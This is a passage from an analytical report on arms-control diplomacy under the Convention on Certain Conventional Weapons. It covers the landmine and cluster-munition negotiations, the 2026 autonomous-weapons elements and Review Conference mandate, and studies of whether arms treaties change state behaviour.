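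Austria wrote the draft, and the final negotiation took place in Oslo in September 1997. The rules there allowed the text to be adopted by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay, and a right to withdraw in wartime. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have blocked the text until it got all of them. In Oslo the other delegations refused, the United States said it would not sign, and they adopted the treaty without it. In December, 122 states signed.

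Britain, France and Germany joined the Ottawa Convention, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas stayed out, so the treaty did not cover most of the largest stockpiles.

Anti-vehicle mines remained a CCW matter. The 1996 rules let armies bury anti-vehicle mines that detectors cannot find, and one such mine can close a road to farmers and aid convoys for years. In 2001 the United States and Denmark led a proposal to make all anti-vehicle mines detectable and to fit every scattered mine with a device that would destroy or disable it. Most parties came to support some version of this. The main opponents, Russia, China and Pakistan, argued that undetectable mines have military value, that altering old stocks would be expensive, and that the existing protocol was adequate. The talks ended without a new protocol at the Review Conference of November 2006, and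 about 25 states, including the United States, declared that they would follow similar rules as national policy.

American scatterable mines were already designed to self-destruct, so the proposal would have been far less of a burden for the United States than for Russia or China. That doesn't make the proposal cynical, but governments in the CCW tend to favour rules that their own arsenals already meet, and a single government with a different arsenal can block those rules.

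### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Those that fail to explode act much like mines. Israel's bombardment of southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets. At the Review Conference that November, a group of states asked for a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States, Russia and China were among those unwilling to negotiate such rules, and the conference agreed only to further discussion.

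Norway then announced that it would run its own negotiation. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not take part. Britain did, and had hoped to keep some of its cluster munitions, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave them up two days before the Dublin talks ended. The negotiators also made a concession by allowing parties to the convention to fight alongside allies that still use the weapons, which mattered a great deal to NATO members.

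The Norwegian initiative also prompted action in the CCW. In June 2007 the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions there, and in November the parties gave their experts a mandate to do so. By the Review Conference of November 2011 they had a draft protocol. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that had certain safeguards. States could have delayed the ban on newer ones without those safeguards for up to twelve years. The American delegation said the draft would have immediately taken more than two million American cluster munitions out of use. Russia, China, India and Israel were also prepared to accept a similar protocol.

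About fifty states refused a draft treaty that would have permitted modern cluster munitions. Most had already banned the weapon, and Costa Rica spoke for the group on the last day. They argued that the treaty would give legal cover to a weapon that much of the world had just outlawed. The ICRC opposed the draft for similar reasons.

It is hard to say whether they were right. The draft would have removed many old munitions, which generally leave the most duds, from arsenals that no other treaty covered. It would also have helped any government that wanted to defend its use of newer ones. The episode shows that consensus gives a veto to supporters of strong rules as well as to opponents, because a text passes only if every party finds it at least as acceptable as having no text. The 2008 convention had made failure in the CCW more tolerable for the states that belonged to it, so they were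 able to reject a weak protocol. The opponents of landmines had no such alternative in May 1996, and they accepted a weak protocol.

### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to September 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons began with four days of informal discussion in May 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts took them over in 2017. The Group completed eleven guiding principles in 2019. These were easy to accept because they mostly restated positions governments already held, such as that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people, not machines, are answerable for using them.

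The first attempt to go further failed in 2021, when the Group could not agree on substantive recommendations for the Review Conference that December. Many states wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States and India were among the opponents. The conference only extended the Group's work, and the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists two five-day sessions for the following year.

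Supporters of a treaty then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia, India, Belarus and Mali against. A year later the vote was 166 to 3. In 2025 more than 150 states again voted in favour, but the United States, one of the most important opponents, hardened its position and voted against, having supported the earlier resolutions. None of these resolutions is binding or opens treaty negotiations, but the votes show that the opponents are few.

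In Geneva the parties had meanwhile given the Group its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the Group, said the parties had asked the Group to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, but it needed until September 2026. In a November 2025 working paper published by the UN (2025), several states said the chair's draft was already "a sufficient basis" for completing the task. The peace organisation WILPF counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of that draft when the March 2026 session opened, and over 70 when it closed, after a group of African states joined them.

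Other business in the CCW had almost stopped. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted its set of elements, which includes a definition and a requirement of human judgement and control. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, gives the best account of what was given up to reach agreement. In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result" of 30 days of formal meetings. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of drafting. Brazil said the text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and that the language on prohibitions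 was weaker. Mexico, Cuba, Panama and Switzerland expressed similar regrets.

Russia welcomed the result but told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that the Group should remain "a forum for discussions". The elements were not binding, as Panama pointed out, so Russia gave up nothing by agreeing to them. The September consensus is therefore poor evidence that Russia would accept similar wording in a protocol.

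### The Review Conference of November 2026

The governments came to the Review Conference wanting different things from the next mandate. The table combines what they told the preparatory meeting with press accounts of the conference.

| Government | Preferred mandate |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiate a binding protocol, within one year |
| Switzerland | Negotiate, with a binding instrument as the aim and non-binding parts possible |
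| Peru | Turn the elements into more specific rules, with the widest possible support |
| France | Negotiate an instrument of unspecified legal form, if others agree |
| Britain, Germany | Build on the elements, with no legal form specified |
| China | Whatever all parties can accept |
| India | Continue deliberating, with enough time |
| United States | Spend five years on non-binding guidelines |
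| Russia | Continue discussing, with no new restrictions |

Several governments in the middle are hard to place. Peru had joined a Latin American and Caribbean call for binding rules in 2023, but its ambassador was to chair the committee that would handle the subject, and in a September statement it acknowledged the differences over legal form. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the states that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, and China among those willing to consider a protocol. China's willingness would be significant if it lasted, but China risked little by sounding flexible while Russia and the United States were objecting.

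The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The dispute was over observers, the organisations and others that attend without being parties. Russia had raised the issue in September, at the opening of the preparatory meeting. According to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), Russia's delegate said that observers had used earlier meetings to make "politicized" accusations against states. He argued that the rules of procedure gave non-governmental and regional bodies no automatic right to speak. Russia let the preparatory meeting go ahead on the condition that observers kept to their specialities and accused nobody, and said its agreement would lapse if they did not.

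In November, Russia wanted the rules changed so that observers such as the European Union could not speak, according to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report by the Swiss weekly WOZ. The delegates got around the dispute by negotiating informally behind closed doors from Tuesday. Russia failed to stop the talks, but observers could no longer watch them and so lost some of their ability to embarrass governments.

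Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegation was looking for an agreement. That may be a fair account of how the two delegations behaved, but their positions were closer than their conduct. The American proposal, which NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes, would have allowed five years for guidelines that no state had to follow. In September the United States had given practical reasons for a long mandate. It said the experts needed more sessions each year and specialised subgroups, and had run out of time on questions such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The Ottawa and cluster-munition treaties support her, but the governments that negotiated them had already agreed on the aim.

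At a reception in the Palais des Nations on Monday evening, Reto Wollenmann, an adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, showed a Peruvian colleague an early version of the compromise on his phone. The paragraph proposed opening the way to negotiations and letting states decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. WOZ reports that the Peruvian nodded and that Wollenmann went on to the American and Russian representatives.

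States agreed on a text only in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and it did not include the word "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some countries had rejected that word and finally accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026). The Group has two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus and, as Jurist reports, to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

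The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty in an Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

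The choice of verb in the mandate probably mattered less than the time delegates spent arguing over it suggests. The CCW's mandate on cluster munitions did say "negotiate", and four years of talks produced no agreement. The mandate that led to Protocol V called only for an instrument and did not fix its legal form, yet the parties adopted a binding protocol within a year. The difference was that by late 2003 no party objected to Protocol V strongly enough to block it, partly because so many of its duties apply only where feasible. The new mandate has one advantage over another round of general discussion. The Group has to produce a draft, so governments will have to object to particular sentences.

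### The case for consensus, and against it

Singapore put the argument for consensus most plainly in September. Its delegate said binding rules would be the gold standard, but if the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons did not join, the treaty "would then hardly be considered effective". South Korea, Japan and India made related points, and South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the subject to another forum. Wollenmann considers it valuable in itself that the United States, China and Russia still work together on the laws of war. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council, as WOZ notes, but it still attends the CCW.

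The landmine treaties support this argument, since the major powers that refused the Ottawa Convention joined Amended Protocol II. But a state that helps write a protocol may take years to join it. The United States, which heavily influenced Protocol IV in 1995, did not accept it until 2009.

Critics answer that the states with the most to lose decide how far the rules go. The September 2026 text is good evidence for this view, since a handful of delegations removed passages that had been in every earlier draft. KSL likewise says that any deal is likely to rest on the lowest common denominator.

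Defenders of the CCW can argue that a weak protocol is sometimes strengthened later. The parties tightened the 1980 landmine rules considerably in 1996, after public pressure had grown. This argument is weaker now, because reopening a protocol also requires consensus and Russia has blocked efforts to reopen the incendiary-weapons protocol for years. A stronger argument is that stricter rules would often bind only the states that need them least. When the cluster-munition draft failed in 2011, the countries with the largest stocks were left with no specific rules on the weapon.

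A two-thirds vote, which Rosert proposes, could have produced a mandate in November, but it would not have made Russia or the United States join the resulting protocol. The threshold would have been 86 of the CCW's 128 parties. According to Jurist, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The vote would have passed if nearly all of those states are parties to the CCW and had voted in line with their stated positions.

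Panama hinted at another route in September when it mentioned Article 8, under which a majority of parties can have a conference called. The supporters could also leave the CCW, as Canada and Norway did, or take a finished draft to the General Assembly. The last route worked for the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted by vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a consensus conference in March 2013.

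Even the threat to leave may be useful. The Norwegian process brought the United States to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2007. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules, which suggests that both would dislike a treaty made without them. But the cluster-munition campaign had Norway to host and pay for it, and a large group of European armies willing to give the weapon up. In 2026, by contrast, Britain, France and Germany were hesitant, and five of Russia's European neighbours had decided to leave the Ottawa Convention.

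### What to expect of adoption and membership

Seven negotiations are too few for a reliable forecast, and international relations were better when the CCW negotiated in the 1990s. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent. The parties adopted rules when the main military powers could follow them with little sacrifice, or when the text was so loose that it hardly constrained them. A binding protocol in 2028 that prohibits systems already important to American or Russian forces would be unprecedented in the CCW. A non-binding document, or a protocol that mostly restates existing law, seems considerably more likely.

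The states that wanted binding rules accepted an open mandate in November because the alternative was nothing. If some of them are preparing their own treaty by 2028, they may themselves block a very weak protocol, as fifty states did in 2011.

If the parties adopt a protocol, the major powers will have shaped it and most of them will probably join, though some may take a decade. A treaty negotiated outside the Convention would have stricter rules, but the United States, Russia, Israel and probably India would not join, at least at first. Those states build or use many of the weapons it would cover.

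This negotiating record doesn't show whether armies would obey a treaty. A government may fight over every word because it expects its lawyers to hold its commanders to the text, or because it wants to remain free to act as it likes. Another may sign without argument because it doesn't intend to comply. Other delegations in Geneva can't easily tell these motives apart. Russia joined the protocols on mines and incendiary weapons and appears to have broken both, while the United States rejected the Ottawa Convention and has hardly used anti-personnel mines since.

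## The draft rules on autonomous weapons

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of elements, which takes up about twenty paragraphs in the conclusions of a report. The elements are not binding, and France reminded the other delegations that week that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. But the experts now have two years to write an instrument and will probably start from these paragraphs, so the paragraphs are the best available guide to what a protocol might contain.

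This section quotes the definition as adopted. Unless a later source is named, the wording of the other provisions comes from *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Delegates changed that draft considerably in 2026. Machine-made transcripts of their last week of talks record many of the changes, but not every final sentence.

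Each provision can be tested against one hypothetical case. An artillery brigade launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, into an area six kilometres by four behind enemy lines. The munition spends up to 30 minutes searching for self-propelled howitzers, guns mounted on tracked, armoured vehicles. When its software recognises one in the camera image, the munition dives onto it and explodes, without anyone approving the choice of target.

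### The definition

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted definition, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify a target, choose it and attack it with no operator stepping in, "in a way that results in loss of life". The brigade's munition meets this definition because it does all three without an operator and would kill the howitzer's crew.

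In November 2024 the Group's provisional text was slightly wider than the adopted one. It covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so it might have covered a weapon that chooses one target from a list compiled by an analyst. The adopted text may not cover that weapon, because it requires the system to identify the target as well. Neither version covers decision-support software as long as a person decides on each attack.

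Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the Group understood the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, it depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A test based on capability avoids the weakness in Protocol III's design-based definition and narrows the approval-button loophole. If a weapon can attack with the button switched off, the definition covers it even when the army always leaves the button on. A weapon that cannot attack without approval stays outside the definition unless a software update gives it that ability.

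Under the December draft, a system remains covered when a human operator sets the parameters of the target, so the brigade's munition is not exempt just because the brigade programmed it to look for howitzers. Without this clause the definition would cover very little, because somebody always has to specify what such a weapon looks for.

By September the clause had a second sentence about a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this meant a group the attackers had determined, such as a particular formation they had identified. Letting the system make its own choice from a class of targets does not take it out of the definition. If scouts find four howitzers in an orchard and the brigade sends the munition against that battery, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, even though the software still picks which of the four to hit.

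The same munition would thus be covered on one mission but not on another, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability. The United States had described this situation to the Group in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020). Under American definitions, a missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at a particular tank, and autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area. Governments that want fewer restrictions may try to widen the exception by treating every enemy gun in a district as one formation. The chair's explanation counts against that reading, but it is in a meeting record, not in the definition.

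Sari sees a different problem in the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a military weather station supplying data to a missile battery. The chair said the new phrase meant the same. Sari doubts this because the components of a modern network can combine differently from one attack to the next. One sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. Read literally, the definition could cover a radar or an analysis program merely because it can contribute. States might then have to review all this equipment as part of a weapon.

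Stop Killer Robots wanted the word "lethal" removed. The word has little practical effect, because a system that can kill remains covered even when an army uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

### Prohibited systems and uses

The elements have two tiers. The first prohibits certain systems and uses, and the second restricts the rest.

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. It also prohibits attacks on civilians. The howitzer munition carries an ordinary warhead and can be aimed at military targets, so it passes these tests.

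A further prohibition applies when the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Whether it applies depends on the munition's software and where it is used. If trials showed that the munition often mistook combine harvesters for howitzers, launching it over farmland at harvest time would be unlawful, while launching it over an empty desert might not be. But the draft gives no acceptable rate of error, so two governments could get identical trial results and reach opposite conclusions about whether they may use the munition. The landmine protocol, by contrast, sets failure rates for self-destructing mines, and laboratories can test whether mines meet them.

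The December draft also covered more than use. Under one paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that could not be used lawfully, except for a minimum number kept for training and countermeasures. The chair deleted this paragraph on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The paragraph would not have covered the brigade's munition, which can be used lawfully. Without the paragraph, though, the elements follow the CCW's usual pattern of restricting use and leaving governments free to build the weapons.

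### Human judgement and control

The restrictions in the second tier rest on the idea that people must stay in charge of what the weapon does. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", where "human" describes both nouns. The adopted text refers instead to "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only judgement, so control could consist of limits built into the software.

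Israel supported the change for roughly this reason. According to another United Nations transcript, it said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested that someone had to supervise the weapon throughout its operation. Britain also preferred the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Portugal thought control was inherently human.

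Ireland had suggested that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defences, which may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The ICRC took a middle position. It held that the user must control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

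The December draft lists measures for achieving this, and the brigade could satisfy all of them without much trouble:

- A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations. The brigade's commander and legal adviser do this before launch.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The munition seeks one type of vehicle for 30 minutes over 24 square kilometres and can explode only once.
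- No significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself, including through learning in flight. The software is fixed before launch.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. The munition destroys itself after 30 minutes.
- A defined perimeter, and military targets only.

The most important wording in the measure is "and/or", because it means a self-destruct timer is enough, even if the enemy jams the radio link and the brigade cannot call the munition back. Suppose a bus full of civilians stops beside a howitzer in the twentieth minute. The commander judged the likely harm to civilians before launch, when the road was empty, and the measure does not require anyone to be able to stop the attack now. General law requires an attacker to call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, but only when that is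 feasible.

Some of the limits became looser in 2026. The draft before delegates in September no longer mentioned the number of attacks, and Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it restored. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, and that two of them required the user only to be able to do certain things. It considered them a bare minimum that every army should meet.

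The draft rules build on the Group's 2023 conclusion that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* describes. The Group spent three more years adding detail to that conclusion, some of which delegates removed at the end.

### Review, testing and accountability

Before deploying the munition, the government should conduct a legal review of whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If engineers later retrain the software to recognise missile launchers as well, that change would probably have a "significant impact" on how the system selects targets and call for another review. The government should also test the munition in realistic simulations, train the crews in what it can and cannot do, reduce bias in its data, and address automation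 bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The December draft uses "should" for all these duties and describes them as additional to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the Group to delete that description so that the duties could become legal requirements. By September, the duty of legal review seems to have moved closer to a legal requirement, because Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal review among those containing "must". Türkiye immediately added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

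The July draft required the systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The adopted text omits most of this language, and the chair's summary mentions only a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of a system can be understood. Losing traceability may have the largest practical effect. Unless the brigade's munition transmits or stores a record of what its sensors detected, the army using it may be unable to work out why it attacked a particular vehicle.

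If an autonomous weapon destroys an armoured ambulance that it misidentified as a howitzer, the state and the individuals concerned remain responsible under the December draft, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The state must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. It does not have to publish its findings or send them to the country whose ambulance it hit. In September the chair shortened one of the last paragraphs, probably the one on investigations, so that it did not interfere in states' "internal matters".

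The table sorts the December draft's provisions by what they would add to international humanitarian law if a protocol made them binding.

| Provision | Verb | Addition to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| No inherently unlawful weapons, no attacks on civilians | Prohibited | None |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Prohibited | Little, since indiscriminate attacks are already unlawful |
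| No making, stockpiling or transfer of unlawful systems | "Shall" | Probably the largest, but deleted |
| Human judgement and control | "Is needed" | Disputed |
| Limits on targets, time and area, and a way to stop | "Should" | Specific precautions that existing law leaves to the commander |
| No self-modification of the mission | "Should" | A new technical rule |
| Legal review | "Should" | None for parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, a new duty for some others |
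| Testing, training, reducing bias | "Should" | Detail about duties that mostly exist in general form |
| Responsibility, suppression of violations | "Must" | None |
| Internal investigation of incidents | "Must" | Somewhat wider than the duty to investigate suspected war crimes |

The draft mostly uses strong verbs for rules that states already have and weak verbs for rules that would change something. A protocol that kept this pattern could be legally binding and still require very little new of armies. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework". Days later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the final report as "significantly watered down".

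### Compliance, disputes and withdrawal

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS has no clause on verification, reports to other parties, consultation, disputes or withdrawal. The chair's summary of the adopted elements mentions none of these subjects. The closest provision encourages states to voluntarily exchange practices on legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets.

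The December draft requires less than the landmine protocol, which includes duties to consult, report and punish, and less than Protocol V, which also requires consultation. The draft shares their duty to train personnel and the landmine protocol's duty to suppress violations. It refers in general terms to individual accountability but does not specify criminal penalties. It goes further than both protocols only in its duty to investigate incidents.

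The gap may shrink if the elements become a protocol. The 2006 compliance mechanism covers a party's obligations under every protocol that binds it, so a state could ask for consultations about the destroyed ambulance. The convention's rules on withdrawal, in Article 9, would also apply. Negotiators also tend to leave clauses on compliance and withdrawal until they know whether they are writing a treaty. But if the parties choose a non-binding document, Article 9 won't apply, and the 2006 mechanism probably won't either, because it concerns legal obligations. The parties would then have to create new arrangements for any reporting or consultation.

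### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both hold that existing law is adequate. At the September meeting where it rejected new restrictions, Russia also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that attacks cause, according to the UN transcript. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. In its 2020 statement, the United States asked whether the concerns were about a type of weapon or about how armies use it. If they are about use, a rule covering the whole type may be the wrong approach, since the same missile can be used in ways that raise those concerns and in ways that don't.

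This argument has considerable merit. Nobody needs a new treaty to condemn a commander who launches the howitzer munition over a road full of ambulances, knowing that it cannot tell them from military targets, because the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians already applies to every weapon.

Governments agree on the principles but disagree about what they require. In one afternoon in Geneva, Singapore said it was impossible for people to keep control throughout an air-defence operation, Canada treated control measures as a choice that depended on context, and the ICRC said that all of them were necessary. A commander who asked whether the law required a working recall signal would have received three different answers. Belgium had said in March that military commanders "need a clear framework" because they would be accountable if something went wrong (United Nations transcript).

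The CCW's own history also weakens the American and Russian position. Both countries accepted the landmine rules even though a general ban on indiscriminate attacks already existed when states wrote them. A deminer can test whether a mine is detectable, which is not possible for a general principle like distinction. This history is also a problem for supporters of the September text, because most of its elements are too general to have that advantage.

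León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the gap instead arises because international law governs human decisions, while a system that adapts to its surroundings may kill people whom nobody decided to attack. The Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), a summary from the research institute where he works, adds that current proposals concentrate on human control and do little for cases where it is absent. Such cases are a problem for criminal law, which usually requires intent or knowledge. They are less of a problem for state responsibility, since a government answers for what its armed forces do whether or not any officer intended the result. The elements repeat that people and states remain responsible but do not specify which person.

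By August 2026, 66 of the 128 CCW parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Some may only want clearer wording for duties they think they already have, so the figure does not measure how many think the law is inadequate.

### Stronger proposals

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls for a binding treaty with two additions. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police forces might use these weapons and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them. It returned to the subject after the Review Conference in *Machines should not make life and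 death decisions* (2026).

The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, howitzers, radars and warships. These are always military objects, whereas a bus carrying soldiers is a target only while it carries them, and it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a munition reaches it. Earlier drafts contained this limit, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

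Under both additions, the brigade could still launch its munition against howitzers, but it could not set it to search for men with rifles or for pickup trucks, which many armed groups use as transport. The additions would give the howitzer's crew little protection. If they climbed out and raised their hands, the munition would still recognise a howitzer and attack.

The proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, almost the same wording that the landmine treaties use to describe a mine. The ICRC would in effect apply the Ottawa Convention's rule for mines to autonomous weapons, prohibiting those triggered by people but permitting those triggered by vehicles. The largest military powers refused to join that convention, so they are unlikely to welcome the same rule for autonomous weapons.

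The ICRC has long wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons as well. The prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate partly does this, and in August the ICRC relied on the July draft's requirements of predictability and reliability to make it workable. Delegates removed those words a few weeks later, so the draft still contains the prohibition but lacks much of the text that would have explained it.

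States have written fuller texts than the elements. In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles based on existing law, while a group of mostly Latin American states submitted a draft Protocol VI that would have required meaningful human control. Proposals for a body to check compliance have come mainly from people outside government. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, which an international organisation could later examine to confirm that a person had ordered the attack.

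Such a body would face resistance even from governments that joined the September consensus. Before the Group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An inspector investigating why the munition hit an ambulance would probably ask for both.

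## How other arms treaties have fared with and without verification

Whether inspection would be worth pushing for in the Geneva talks, despite opposition, depends partly on what it has achieved under other treaties. The evidence comes from statistical studies of many treaties and from the histories of a few that ban a whole type of weapon.

### What the statistical studies found

The broadest study covers treaties on every subject. Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, and his colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In an article for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says they reviewed 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They pooled the results of the 82 better evaluations. Because these measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the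 team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments wanted. Among other treaties, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice associated with better results. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

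Poirier and Hoffman's advice that treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" goes further than this evidence allows, at least for weapons. The findings look bad for the CCW on two counts, because it has no enforcement and apparently would not gain much from oversight alone. But a Z-statistic measures how confidently a study can rule out zero effect, not the size of the effect. "Oversight" in this literature also probably means mostly committees that read governments' reports on human rights, which is closer to the CCW's annual reporting than to inspecting a chemical plant. And Poirier and Hoffman concede that researchers may have studied many of the treaties too little to detect an effect.

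Two of their weaker findings are also relevant to the CCW. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have less effect, possibly because consensus among many governments dilutes the text. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. The US Army's rifle laser fits the second finding, since the Pentagon cancelled it eight days before the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV.

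Two other studies deal directly with war. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and estimated how many enemy civilians each side killed on purpose. They used regression to test whether states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer, controlling for type of government, the length of the war, and each side's aims and strategy. They measured strategy by the share of the war each side spent on each method of fighting. The Boers, for instance, scored 70 for guerrilla warfare, which they used for about 70 per cent of their war with Britain.

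They found no evidence that the conventions saved civilians, even when both sides had joined. Strategy mattered much more. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and in wars for expansive aims. The result held when they left out the two world wars, and again when they left out occupations.

The study covers broad duties towards civilians rather than limits on a particular weapon, and it excludes civil wars. Wars between states have also been so few that a modest effect could easily go undetected. Still, the study is a reason for caution about any protocol on autonomous weapons that mostly repeats the general duty to spare civilians, as much of the September 2026 text does.

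Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, scored compliance separately for subjects such as prisoners, poison gas and the treatment of civilians, and reached a less pessimistic conclusion. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than those that had not, but ratification made no difference to other governments' compliance. When both sides had ratified, each side's conduct matched the other's more closely. Compliance was generally good on chemical and biological weapons and poor on the treatment of civilians.

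These two results are compatible, because Valentino and his colleagues studied the subject on which armies behave worst. But Morrow's scores depend on historians' judgments about messy events, and two enemies may behave alike because the war is brutal, not because each is responding to the other. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, Chilton points out that Germany treated prisoners from the eastern and western fronts very differently in the Second World War. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners, which fits Morrow's account, but Nazi racial ideology explains the difference at least as well.

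### Who joins, and why it matters

All these studies face a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose six states have never wanted a certain weapon and four depend on it. The six sign a ban and the four stay out. A researcher comparing the two groups would find perfect compliance among members and frequent use among non-members, even though the ban had changed nothing.

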